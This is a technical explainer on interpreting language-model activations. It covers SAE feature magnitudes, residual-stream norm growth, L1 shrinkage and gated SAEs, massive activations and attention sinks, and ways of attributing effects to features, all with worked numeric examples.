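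Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, solved the problem differently in SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. They let the lengths of the decoder directions vary but penalised the product of each value and the length of its decoder direction, which they called the "feature activation". In the opening example, the two feature activations would be 1 and 2. Anyone who downloads an SAE should check which convention it follows before ranking its features. The same correction works for neurons, and Geva and colleagues ranked them by the size of the activation times the length of the output vector.

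A longer contribution can have a smaller effect on the difference between two tokens' logits. If the unembedding rows for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a contribution of length 2 along (0.71, 0.71) raises both logits by 1.41 and leaves their difference unchanged. A contribution of length 1 along (0.71, −0.71) raises the "yes" logit by 1.41 relative to the "no" logit.

Some researchers instead divide a value by the unit's maximum over a large sample of text. Suppose feature A has a value of 3 and a maximum of 4, feature B has a value of 6 and a maximum of 60, and both decoder directions have length 1. B contributes twice as much as A, but A is at 75% of its maximum and B is at 10%. The relative value therefore doesn't show which feature contributes more, but it does show how close a token comes to the feature's strongest examples, which helps in judging whether a label based on those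 examples applies.

The maximum also depends on the sample. Adding text to the corpus can raise it but not lower it, and a single strange token can double it, which halves every value expressed as a fraction of the maximum. Percentiles are more stable, but one has to state whether they include zeros. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, its weakest positive value is higher than 99.9% of all its values but is the lowest of the positive ones.

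Templeton and colleagues measured the strength of their interventions in multiples of each feature's maximum activation. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. However, the same multiple can produce interventions of very different sizes. At 5 times its maximum, feature A would contribute a vector of length 20, and feature B one of length 300. Multiples of 5 and 10 are also far outside the range of values on ordinary text, so these results are weak evidence of what a feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

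### One direction in two layers

The residual stream vector usually gets longer as it passes through the layers, because every block adds to it. If 36 blocks each added a vector of length 1, the sum would have length √36 = 6 if the vectors were all perpendicular and 36 if they all pointed the same way. Real models differ a lot in how much the stream grows. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the norm rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

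Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tracked individual coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, averaging across 1,000 texts. Most coordinates were small in the early layers and grew progressively, usually without changing sign. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe much larger growth, often by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. The difference may come partly from massive activations and partly from the range of layers measured, since starting at the embeddings includes the earliest growth.

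This growth reduces the effect of a contribution of fixed size on the next block. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a block that reads a normalised stream depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length, and a fixed addition turns a longer stream less. If the stream has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 2 turns it by about 11 degrees. If the stream is 4.3 times as long, the same addition turns it by less than 3 degrees. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the growth makes it harder for later layers to change the stream substantially. In its experiments, the stream of a standard model became up to 120 times as long as that of an alternative design meant to avoid this problem.

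We should divide the component along a direction by the residual stream's norm in each layer to compare how much of that direction the next block receives. If the component is 3 in two layers, and the stream's norm is 30 in the first and 120 in the second, the direction's share falls from 0.1 to 0.025. SAEs sometimes include a similar correction. Templeton and colleagues multiplied the model's activations by a constant so that their average squared norm equalled the number of coordinates. If SAEs for two layers both use this convention, a contribution of length 2 is the same fraction of a typical stream vector in each layer.

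Dividing by the norm doesn't account for the learned gains of the normalisation layers. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 models and found that these gains tend to grow with depth, especially before the MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of them rose with depth in nearly the same way. If the gain doubled between the two layers in the example, the amount that reaches the second block's weights would fall by half rather than by three quarters. But a block can offset larger gains with smaller input weights, so the gains alone don't show how strongly it responds. For a particular neuron, it is better to calculate how much the direction changes the pre-activation, which depends on both the gains and the weights.

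The direct effect of a contribution on the logits does not depend on which layer added it, because the final normalisation divides everything in the stream by the same number. If a neuron in layer 3 and a neuron in layer 30 both add (1, −2) to the stream, they have the same direct effect on the "yes" and "no" logits, however much the stream grew in between. Their total effects can still differ, because more layers read the earlier contribution.

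The residual stream also accumulates each layer's output, so its value along a direction at layer 25 includes whatever was already there at layer 5. If the value is 3 at both layers, the layers between them made no net change along that direction, and the second 3 should not be counted as new evidence.

### Does a larger value mean more of the concept?

After these corrections, we can say which contribution is larger, but not yet whether the text contains more of the concept. A larger value means more of the concept under a common definition of a linear representation, which Chris Olah set out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The definition has two parts. "Composition as addition" means that the model represents several features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes the feature's intensity but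 not its meaning. All the vectors on a ray from zero then represent the same thing at different strengths, although a bias can move the zero point.

The definition also covers features with more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as directions evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart. The angle gives the day and the length gives its intensity. If Tuesday is the direction (1, 0), a faint Tuesday could be the vector (1, 0) and a strong one (3, 0). But a Wednesday of length 3 has a component of 3 × cos 51° ≈ 1.9 along the Tuesday direction, which is more than the faint Tuesday's component of 1. So even where intensity works as scaling, a larger value along a direction doesn't always mean more of the concept that direction is named after.

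Olah warned that these definitions might not last, and they don't establish that real models satisfy them. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, explicitly assumes that a feature's magnitude reflects the strength of its concept. It cites a 2024 paper by Csordás and colleagues as a counterexample to the broader hypothesis behind SAEs, but maintains that the hypothesis is still useful.

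A network could use size to store order, which would violate intensity as scaling. For example, it might multiply the vector for the first letter of a word by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. A value of 0.1 along the direction for "b" would mean that "b" is the second letter, not that it is faintly present. Doubling the value wouldn't give a stronger "b", and might give something the network couldn't decode.

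The size of a feature's activation in a language model can measure a quantity. For example, some dense features in Gemma track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, so it makes little sense to read a larger value as greater confidence or a better example of a sentence.

One feature's value can also understate how strongly a concept is present when several features represent that concept. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was often zero on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another feature specific to Arabic script was active exactly there. To look for similar gaps in broader concepts, Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each concept was to 160,000 short pieces of text. The results gave some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, though it was unclear whether this explained all the gaps.

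### How specificity changes with the activation

A feature's specificity is the probability that its concept is present, given that the feature has a certain value. For the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues could estimate this without human judgement. They gave each token s a score,

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is positive if the token is more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They then sorted the tokens by the feature's value, which is how they arrived at the shares of 25% for the weakest activations and 98% for values above 5. Arabic script made up 81% of all tokens on which the feature was active but only 0.13% of the training tokens, so even 25% is about 190 times the base rate. A weak activation was therefore real evidence of Arabic script, although it was wrong three times out of four.

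Some of the decline at low values can come from the scoring method. Bricken and colleagues scored a DNA feature in the same way and found that all ten randomly chosen examples above a value of 6 were DNA sequences. At lower values, the score often disagreed with the feature, in some cases because the score missed DNA sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters.

No simple formula can detect a reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the text fitted a feature's description. They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features. A score of 3 meant that the description cleanly matched the text on which the feature was active, 2 and 1 meant looser connections, and 0 meant that the whole passage was irrelevant.

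For all four features, the texts with strong activations fitted the description well, and the fit worsened as the activations weakened. Almost all of the bridge feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. The transit feature activated weakly even on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues had chosen these features because they were easy to describe, so the results don't show how a typical feature behaves.

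"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests several explanations for the weak activations, including that the model might use the size of an activation to represent confidence, or that the feature might respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The examples for the Golden Gate Bridge feature fit the second explanation better, since a passage about another monument isn't an uncertain reference to the bridge.

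In the other explanations, the weak activations come from errors. The SAE may have failed to separate two features, or the description may be slightly wrong. Features can also interfere with each other when their directions aren't perpendicular. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a vector of length 10 along the first has a component of 2 along the second, even if the second concept is absent. A weak activation alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies.

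### Should the strongest examples name a feature?

The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature". It argues that the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge, according to the ratings in Anthropic's paper. It also estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the name fits fewer than 10% of the activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski's 2026 results suggest a similar problem with neurons, which were harder to tell apart when the test included weaker activations.

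The post also criticises sampling the displayed examples from evenly spaced ranges of activation values. Suppose a feature has a maximum of 10 and is active on 1,000 tokens, with 900 values below 1, 90 between 1 and 5, and 10 above 5. If a dashboard divides the values into ten ranges of equal width and shows the same number of examples from each, half of its examples will come from the 10 strongest activations, which are 1% of the total. If it instead divides the activations into ten equally sized groups, nine of the groups will contain only values below 1.

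Templeton and colleagues give the usual reply, that weak activations affect the output less. They add that setting small values to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. A commenter on the post reports that removing smaller activations increases the model's prediction error less than removing larger ones, but acknowledges that the smaller ones still matter.

The reply is reasonable for a single activation, but many weak activations can add up. If the three groups in the example have average values of 0.5, 3 and 7.5, their totals are 450, 270 and 75, so the activations below 1 account for 57% of the total and those above 5 for only 9%. The Arabic feature, by contrast, had most of its total activation on Arabic text. Researchers therefore have to measure, for each feature, whether the name describes most of what it contributes.

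The criticism matters more for some uses than for others. Someone who steers with a feature at 10 times its maximum activation can largely ignore its weak activations. But someone who stops a model whenever a "code error" feature is active would get many false alarms. With a higher threshold, they would avoid false alarms but miss some real errors. A label for such a feature should include the minimum activation at which it applies and how often it is correct above that value.

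### How an L1 penalty shrinks feature values

The values themselves can also be systematically too low. The usual penalty on the sum of the feature values, called an L1 penalty, lowers every positive value, including those of features that ought to be active. Suppose an activation vector contains exactly a times a feature's decoder direction, which has length 1, and no other feature is involved. With a penalty of strength λ, the SAE then minimises

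(a − f)² + λf

over f ≥ 0. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if this is negative. With λ = 2, a true size of 10 becomes 9, a true size of 2 becomes 1, and anything up to 1 becomes 0. The first size was five times the second, but after shrinkage it is nine times as large. Shrinkage therefore distorts comparisons between values, and it does so most when one of them is small.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the problem to the encoder's two jobs, deciding which features are active and estimating how large they are. The penalty is useful for the first job because it keeps most features at zero, but it biases the second. Their gated SAE separates the two. One part of the encoder computes a gate, which is open if a weighted sum is positive, and another computes the size:

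value = size if the gate is open, otherwise 0

Suppose the encoder weights give 3 on one token and 1.5 on another, and the feature should be active only above 2. An ordinary ReLU encoder can do this with a bias of −2, but it then returns 1 and 0. A gated encoder can apply the bias of −2 only to the gate, so it returns 3 and 0. The gate and the size calculation share the directions of their encoder weights but have separate scales and biases.

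The gated SAE applies the L1 penalty only to the gate's positive weighted sums. Another loss term trains these sums to reconstruct the vector well by themselves, so the gate learns to open for features that help with reconstruction. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't change the real decoder and bring the bias back.

To measure shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a ratio that equals 1 if the reconstructions have the right length on average and falls below 1 if they are too short. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, ordinary SAEs scored below 1, and stronger penalties made the shrinkage worse. Gated SAEs scored about 1 and needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs to reconstruct activations similarly well. In a blinded comparison, human raters found features from the two kinds of SAE about equally easy to interpret.

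A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that every feature has the right value, since errors in different features can cancel out. Multiplying an ordinary SAE's values by a correction factor isn't enough either, because the penalty can also affect the directions the SAE learns. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this source of shrinkage because neither penalises a positive value more for being larger. Even for the same model and text, then, a value of 5 from an SAE with an L1 penalty and a value of 5 from a gated SAE may correspond to different amounts of a direction.

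## Recognising very large activations that say little about the input

On some tokens, one coordinate of the residual stream in Qwen2.5-7B has a value of about 13,000, while half of the same token's coordinates are below 5 in absolute value. The large coordinate takes nearly the same value whatever the text is about. Such values, called massive activations, appear in a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text and sometimes at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Ranking a model's coordinates by size therefore puts the same few at the top for almost every text.

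### How large they get

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. They applied a common test, which counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is also more than 1,000 times the median absolute value of that token's coordinates. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one such value. These are some of the sizes:

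| Model | Largest value | Median on the same token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (chat version) | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,625 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,104 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 184 |

Each row comes from a single layer or location, so the maximum over the whole model can be higher. For example, the maximum over all of Qwen2.5-32B is 30,848, rather than the 22,144 in the table.

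The largest values are also very similar to each other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hundredth-largest value was still 12,224, while 99% of values were below about 4.

Larger models in a family usually have larger maximum activations, but differences between families are much greater. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their MLPs, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size. Other differences in training could explain the gap, since there were only two such pairs. A fixed threshold that works for one model may still be useless for another.

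### From one MLP to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these very large activations through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP in the seventh of 36 layers creates them. MLPs in the last two layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

The MLP can create such large values because a gated neuron's activation grows roughly with the square of its gate g when its gate and input weights are nearly parallel. Suppose the two sets of weights are equal, and g is 1 on an ordinary token and 30 on the first token. The activations are then about 0.7 and 900. If the neuron's output weights are 2 in one coordinate and −1 in another, it adds 1,800 and −900 to the stream at the first token. At g = 20, it would add 800 and −400, so the two coordinates become large together and keep the same ratio. In Llama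 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found nearly parallel gate and input weights combined with unusually large output weights in the layers that create or cancel the spikes.

The first token triggers these neurons because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block always applies the same linear transformation to it, which pushes its vector towards the direction that activates these neurons. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced a spike when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. Delimiters can behave similarly because many early-layer heads at a delimiter attend mostly to the delimiter itself.

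Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced the spike to one layer in models from several families. In Qwen3-4B, the normalisation before the MLP first enlarges the first token's vector relative to the others, and the MLP then amplifies it much further. After this layer, the vector has nearly the same direction for different inputs. Qwen3-4B adds no special start token, so a fixed embedding can't explain this similarity. Chen and colleagues observed a sudden jump in Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, but in Gemma and Qwen3.5 the largest values grew more gradually and often peaked in later layers.

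Once the spike is in the residual stream, it stays there because the middle layers' updates to its coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes one such token from another. Suppose a stream vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of them 2,000 and −1,000 and the rest about ±1. Its root mean square is about 35, so RMSNorm turns the two large coordinates into 57.2 and −28.6 and the others into about ±0.03. If the large coordinates were 1,800 and −900 instead, they would also become 57.2 and −28.6. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector, even if the small coordinates differ completely.

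Attention heads can use this constant vector as a default target. A head computes a score for each visible position and applies softmax, so its attention weights must add up to 1 even if no position is relevant. Suppose the first token always scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0. The first token then receives 94% of the attention. If one of the other tokens scores 7 because it is relevant, it receives about 88%, and the first token's share falls to 12%. A token that attracts attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. The sink's normalised vector hardly changes, so the head adds roughly the same vector to the stream whenever it attends to the sink.

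### Separating spikes from sinks

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, which suggests that one requires the other. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among attention heads.

| Design or training change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
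|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function applied to each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output gated separately for each channel, based on the current stream | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions from 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

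The second and third rows show that sinks can form without very large activations. In the last row, the largest activation became ten times larger even though sinks became much rarer. Perplexity changed little in any of these models, so a transformer doesn't need very large activations to predict text well.

Sun and colleagues think sinks substitute for gates. A head whose output can't be switched off can send its attention to the first token instead. This explains why sinks nearly disappear when each channel has a gate that depends on the current stream. The result for late positions also fits their view that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text. The explanation doesn't depend on SwiGLU, because models with GELU, linear or no MLPs also developed both sinks and very large activations. Without a nonlinear MLP, however, the largest activations were only about 640 to 690.

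### Growth during training

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* identifies weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, as an important factor limiting the size of these values. When training continued without weight decay from a point near the peak, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. At a constant learning rate, the massive activation itself only levelled off, so the evidence for a causal effect is clearest for the overall scale of activations.

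The peak of the massive activation also depended on the strength of weight decay, λ. Suppose the optimiser's push towards a larger activation m is c/m, and the pull of weight decay is λm. The two balance when

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ)

Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak. The measured peaks fit this relation well, but the paper inferred the push of c/m from those same peaks, so the fit isn't independent confirmation. These experiments used a model with 51 million parameters. Sun and colleagues found a change in the same direction at 7 billion parameters, where the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 without weight decay.

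Training also determines which coordinates become massive. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds had no coordinates in common among their three largest at the sink. As with other stream coordinates, a list of the massive ones therefore doesn't carry over to a separately trained model. In the main copy, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps. Their share of the sink vector's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

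### Uninformative but important

A value that is the same for every text carries no information about a particular text, but the model may still depend on it. A neuron's bias, for example, is the same for every input. If the weighted sum of the inputs is 1.5 and the bias is −2, a ReLU neuron outputs zero. Without the bias, it outputs 1.5. Massive activations can have a similar function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites earlier work in which models with explicit learned biases in attention did not form massive activations.

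Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much trained models depend on the direction of their massive activations. They replaced the activations in a middle layer with an SAE's reconstruction, then removed only the part along this direction from a group of features aligned with it. The loss of Qwen2.5-7B, normally about 2.5 nats per token, rose by 6.1 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 400. The increase was 2.1 nats in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B.

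Models trained without massive activations work well because they can learn another solution during training. But a model that learned to use massive activations still relies on them, just as a model trained with SiLU relies on SiLU's small negative values.

The effect also depends on how much is removed. Shi and colleagues masked only those coordinates of the attention input that have large normalisation gains, to make the massive token's direction less rigid. This weakened the sinks without eliminating them. In one test, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

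Removing a single coordinate can also be misleading because it underestimates the coordinates' joint importance when each can partly replace the others. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, ablating one of the three main coordinates reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while ablating all three reduced it by 0.08.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

A few huge vectors can dominate statistics computed over all tokens. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along one direction and the others have 0. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000² = 89,100. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 900, that direction accounts for 99% of the total variance, although it does little more than separate the 1% of tokens from the rest.

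Delisle and Tan found this pattern in the middle layers of ten models, where the first principal component held about 70% to 99.9% of the variance. This distorts variance explained, the usual measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Let V be the total variance and w₁ the first component's share. The component then has variance w₁V, and everything outside it has (1 − w₁)V. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the squared reconstruction error is the sum of the error along the component, E₁, and the error outside it, E₂. The unexplained share of the total variance is

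(E₁ + E₂)/V = w₁ · E₁/(w₁V) + (1 − w₁) · E₂/((1 − w₁)V)

The last fraction is the unexplained share outside the first component. SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so E₁ is close to zero and

unexplained share outside / unexplained share overall ≈ 1/(1 − w₁)

If w₁ is 0.99, the factor is 100. An SAE that misses 30% of the variance outside the component then misses only 0.3% overall and reports 99.7% explained. In the models Delisle and Tan measured, this approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the factor was about 890:

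| Model | Share of first component | Variance explained overall | Variance explained outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78% |

Qwen's SAE has the best overall figure in the table and the Gemma SAEs have the worst, but Qwen's is the worst outside the first component.

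### Important features that fail to recur

The dominant direction also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's loss. They then trained SAEs from different random seeds and counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a decoder direction with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features did not recur. For 50 features chosen at random, the number would have been 19 to 27.

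An SAE can reconstruct the same direction with different features in different runs. Suppose it has to reconstruct (10, 0, 0). One feature with the decoder direction (1, 0, 0) can do this with a value of 10. Two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also do it, with values of about 8.33 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each feature in the first pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with either of these, so it wouldn't count as recurring.

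These features look important because setting one to zero breaks the cancellation. Without the second feature of the first pair, the reconstruction is (5, 6.67, 0), so the model receives an activation with a large error in the second coordinate. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models. Removing only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature.

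The type of SAE matters because a TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not the sum of their values. In the example, the single feature has a value of 10 and the pair's values sum to 16.7, so an L1 penalty, which shrinks feature values, favours the single feature. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2 made the most important features more reproducible. The average share of the top 50 features that were also found in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. In ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share was at least 95% in every model tested.

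How one removes a feature also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's positive values with other positive values from the same feature, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Zeroing therefore explains only part of the problem.

### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's correction is to remove the first component before the SAE sees the activation. If v is the unit vector along the component and x is an activation with the mean subtracted, the SAE receives

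x − (v · x)v

They add (v · x)v and the mean back to the SAE's output before passing it to the model, so the model keeps the signal that its attention sinks use.

The correction raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where the most important features had recurred less often than average. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside the component by 34% and the harm from replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction by 44%. For most other models, reconstruction improved only slightly. The correction uses one extra number per token, but when the SAE had one fewer active feature to compensate, 99% of Qwen's reduction in error outside the component remained.

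For an existing SAE, one can exclude features aligned with the component from the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine similarity with v was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of the active dictionary. Of the 50 most important features that remained, 77.5% to 96% recurred. The new ranking also worked better for choosing five features to edit in order to switch a model between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but reached only 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither correction makes SAEs stable in general, since the share of all features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68% after retraining.

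Some models and layers hardly need the correction. Without it, 87% of the top features recurred in Gemma 2 2B and 92% in Gemma 2 9B. The antipodal pair that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found along Gemma 2 2B's first principal component fits this result, because a stable pair leaves little of that component to divide among other features. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first component held only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top features recurred, and removing the component brought no improvement.

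Preparing the training data suitably can also avoid the problem. For the published SAEs in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection, the unexplained share outside the first component was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the overall share. For Qwen Scope, it was about 99 times the overall share when Delisle and Tan included the extreme tokens that its creators had filtered out of training, but only about 3% higher without them. A fair evaluation therefore has to use the same normalisation and filtering as training.

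### Checking for dominant coordinates and directions

The simplest check is to plot each coordinate's largest and median absolute values over a varied set of texts, along with the tokens where the largest values occur. The plot makes it easy to spot a coordinate that reaches 10,000 only at the first token, on every text. The check is worth repeating at several layers. For tracking changes during training, the maximum alone is better than the ratio of maximum to median, because the ratio can rise while the maximum falls if the median falls faster.

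This check can miss a dominant direction spread over many coordinates. A vector of length 2,000 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates has a magnitude of only about 31 in each. Principal component analysis would still find the direction if enough tokens share it.

A second check is to leave the first token out of the statistics but keep it in the model's input, so that later tokens can still attend to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In GPT-2, leaving the first position out of the loss used for the ranking raised the share of top features that recurred from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining the SAE.

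Excluding the first token isn't always enough. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first component still held 99.7% of the variance after that token was removed. Filtering out tokens whose vectors are many times longer than the median catches extreme tokens at any position. For Qwen Scope, cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all removed about 0.8% of activations and gave similar results. Conclusions drawn after filtering apply only to the remaining tokens.

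The third check is to subtract the first principal component and recompute the result, such as variance explained, a feature ranking or the similarity between two tokens. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but removing the first coordinate reduces it to zero. If a result changes this much, it mostly reflected the dominant direction.

Removing one component can leave a second dominant direction in place, so the shares of the next few components are also worth checking. Removing a component can also remove real content, particularly in layers without massive activations, where the first component may represent an ordinary property of the text. Before discarding it, one should check which tokens have extreme values along it, and compare the effect of removing it with that of removing a random direction.

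## Testing whether an activation matters to the output

Suppose two SAE features are active on the same token, one at 12 and the other at 1.5, and both decoder directions have length 1. The first feature adds a vector to the reconstruction that is eight times as long as the second's. Removing the first can still change the output less than removing the second, because the effect also depends on each vector's direction and on how strongly later layers respond to it.

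### Activation times gradient

Let F be the output of interest, such as the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The gradient of F is a vector with one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream, which gives the rate at which F changes when that coordinate changes slightly. Its dot product with a feature's decoder direction d is the slope of F along that direction:

g = d · (gradient of F)

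If the feature's activation is a, removing it subtracts a times d from the stream. As long as the slope stays the same along the way,

change in F when the feature is removed ≈ −a × g

With a slope of 0.01, the first feature contributes about 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 to F, so removing it lowers F by about 0.12. With a slope of −0.8, the second contributes about 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.2, so removing it raises F by about 1.2. The second feature has ten times the effect, in the opposite direction, although both activations are positive. The same formula works for a neuron, with its output weights in place of d.

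A slope can be close to zero because the direction affects both tokens' logits about equally. In the running example, (0.71, 0.71) raises both by the same amount.

Later layers may also fail to respond to the feature. Suppose the only unit that reads the feature's direction is a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −20. Its pre-activation is −8 when the feature is at 12 and −20 when the feature is absent, so it outputs zero in both cases.

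### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

| Test | Cost | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the logits | one matrix multiplication, no text | which tokens the direction promotes directly | leaves out the later layers |
| Gradient attribution | one forward and one backward pass per text, for all features together | the effect of a small change on this text | the slope may change before the activation reaches its new value |
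| Integrated gradients | several backward passes per text | the average slope between a baseline and the actual value, times the distance | depends on the baseline, and the points in between may be unnatural |
| Zero or mean ablation | one forward pass per feature and position | the effect of removing the activation while the rest of the model runs | later layers may compensate, and the model may enter an unnatural state |
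| Patching | as for ablation, plus a suitable second text | the effect of giving the activation the value it has on the other text | misses whatever the two texts have in common |

Projection is most useful near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the effect. Gradient attribution accounts for all later layers but only measures the slope at the current activation. Suppose a later ReLU neuron has pre-activation 3 − a, where a is the feature's activation, and adds its output to F. When a is 5, the pre-activation is −2, so the neuron is off and both the slope and the attribution are zero. But removing the feature raises the pre-activation to 3, and F rises by 3. The attribution misses this effect because of saturation, meaning that the neuron was already off when a reached 3 and raising a further to 5 changed nothing.

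Softmax saturates too. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only tokens, and the logit of "yes" is 6 higher. The probability of "yes" is then 99.75%, and its slope with respect to the logit difference is only about 0.0025. A feature that supplies the whole difference gets an attribution of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, although removing it would lower the probability to 50%. Using the logit difference as F avoids this problem at the output, but the softmax inside attention can still saturate.

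Integrated gradients use the average slope between a baseline and the current value instead of the slope at the current value. In the ReLU example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is −1 as the feature rises from 0 to 3 and zero from 3 to 5. The average is −0.6, and −0.6 × 5 = −3, which is the feature's full contribution. For a single feature, ablation is simpler. Integrated gradients save time when all the features move from their baselines together, because the method divides the total change in F among them. Each feature's share then depends on the path and may not equal the effect of removing that feature alone.

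Ablation requires no assumption about slopes, but later layers can compensate for the missing activation. Suppose a feature with activation a = 2 adds a directly to the output F, and a later ReLU neuron with pre-activation 1.5 − a also adds its output to F. At a = 2, the neuron is off. Ablating the feature turns the neuron on, which adds 1.5, so F falls by only 0.5. Gradient attribution gives the feature a contribution of 2, which is what it supplied on this text. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the feature.

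### What to replace an activation with

Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching differ only in the value b that replaces the activation. The first-order estimate for all three is

change in F ≈ (b − a) × g

Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.5 on the current token, its average over many texts is 5, and the slope of F with respect to the activation is 1. Zero ablation lowers F by 4.5. Mean ablation raises it by 0.5. Patching in a value of 6 from another text raises it by 1.5. The sign of the effect depends on which value replaces the activation, just as the sign of an activation depends on the choice of zero.

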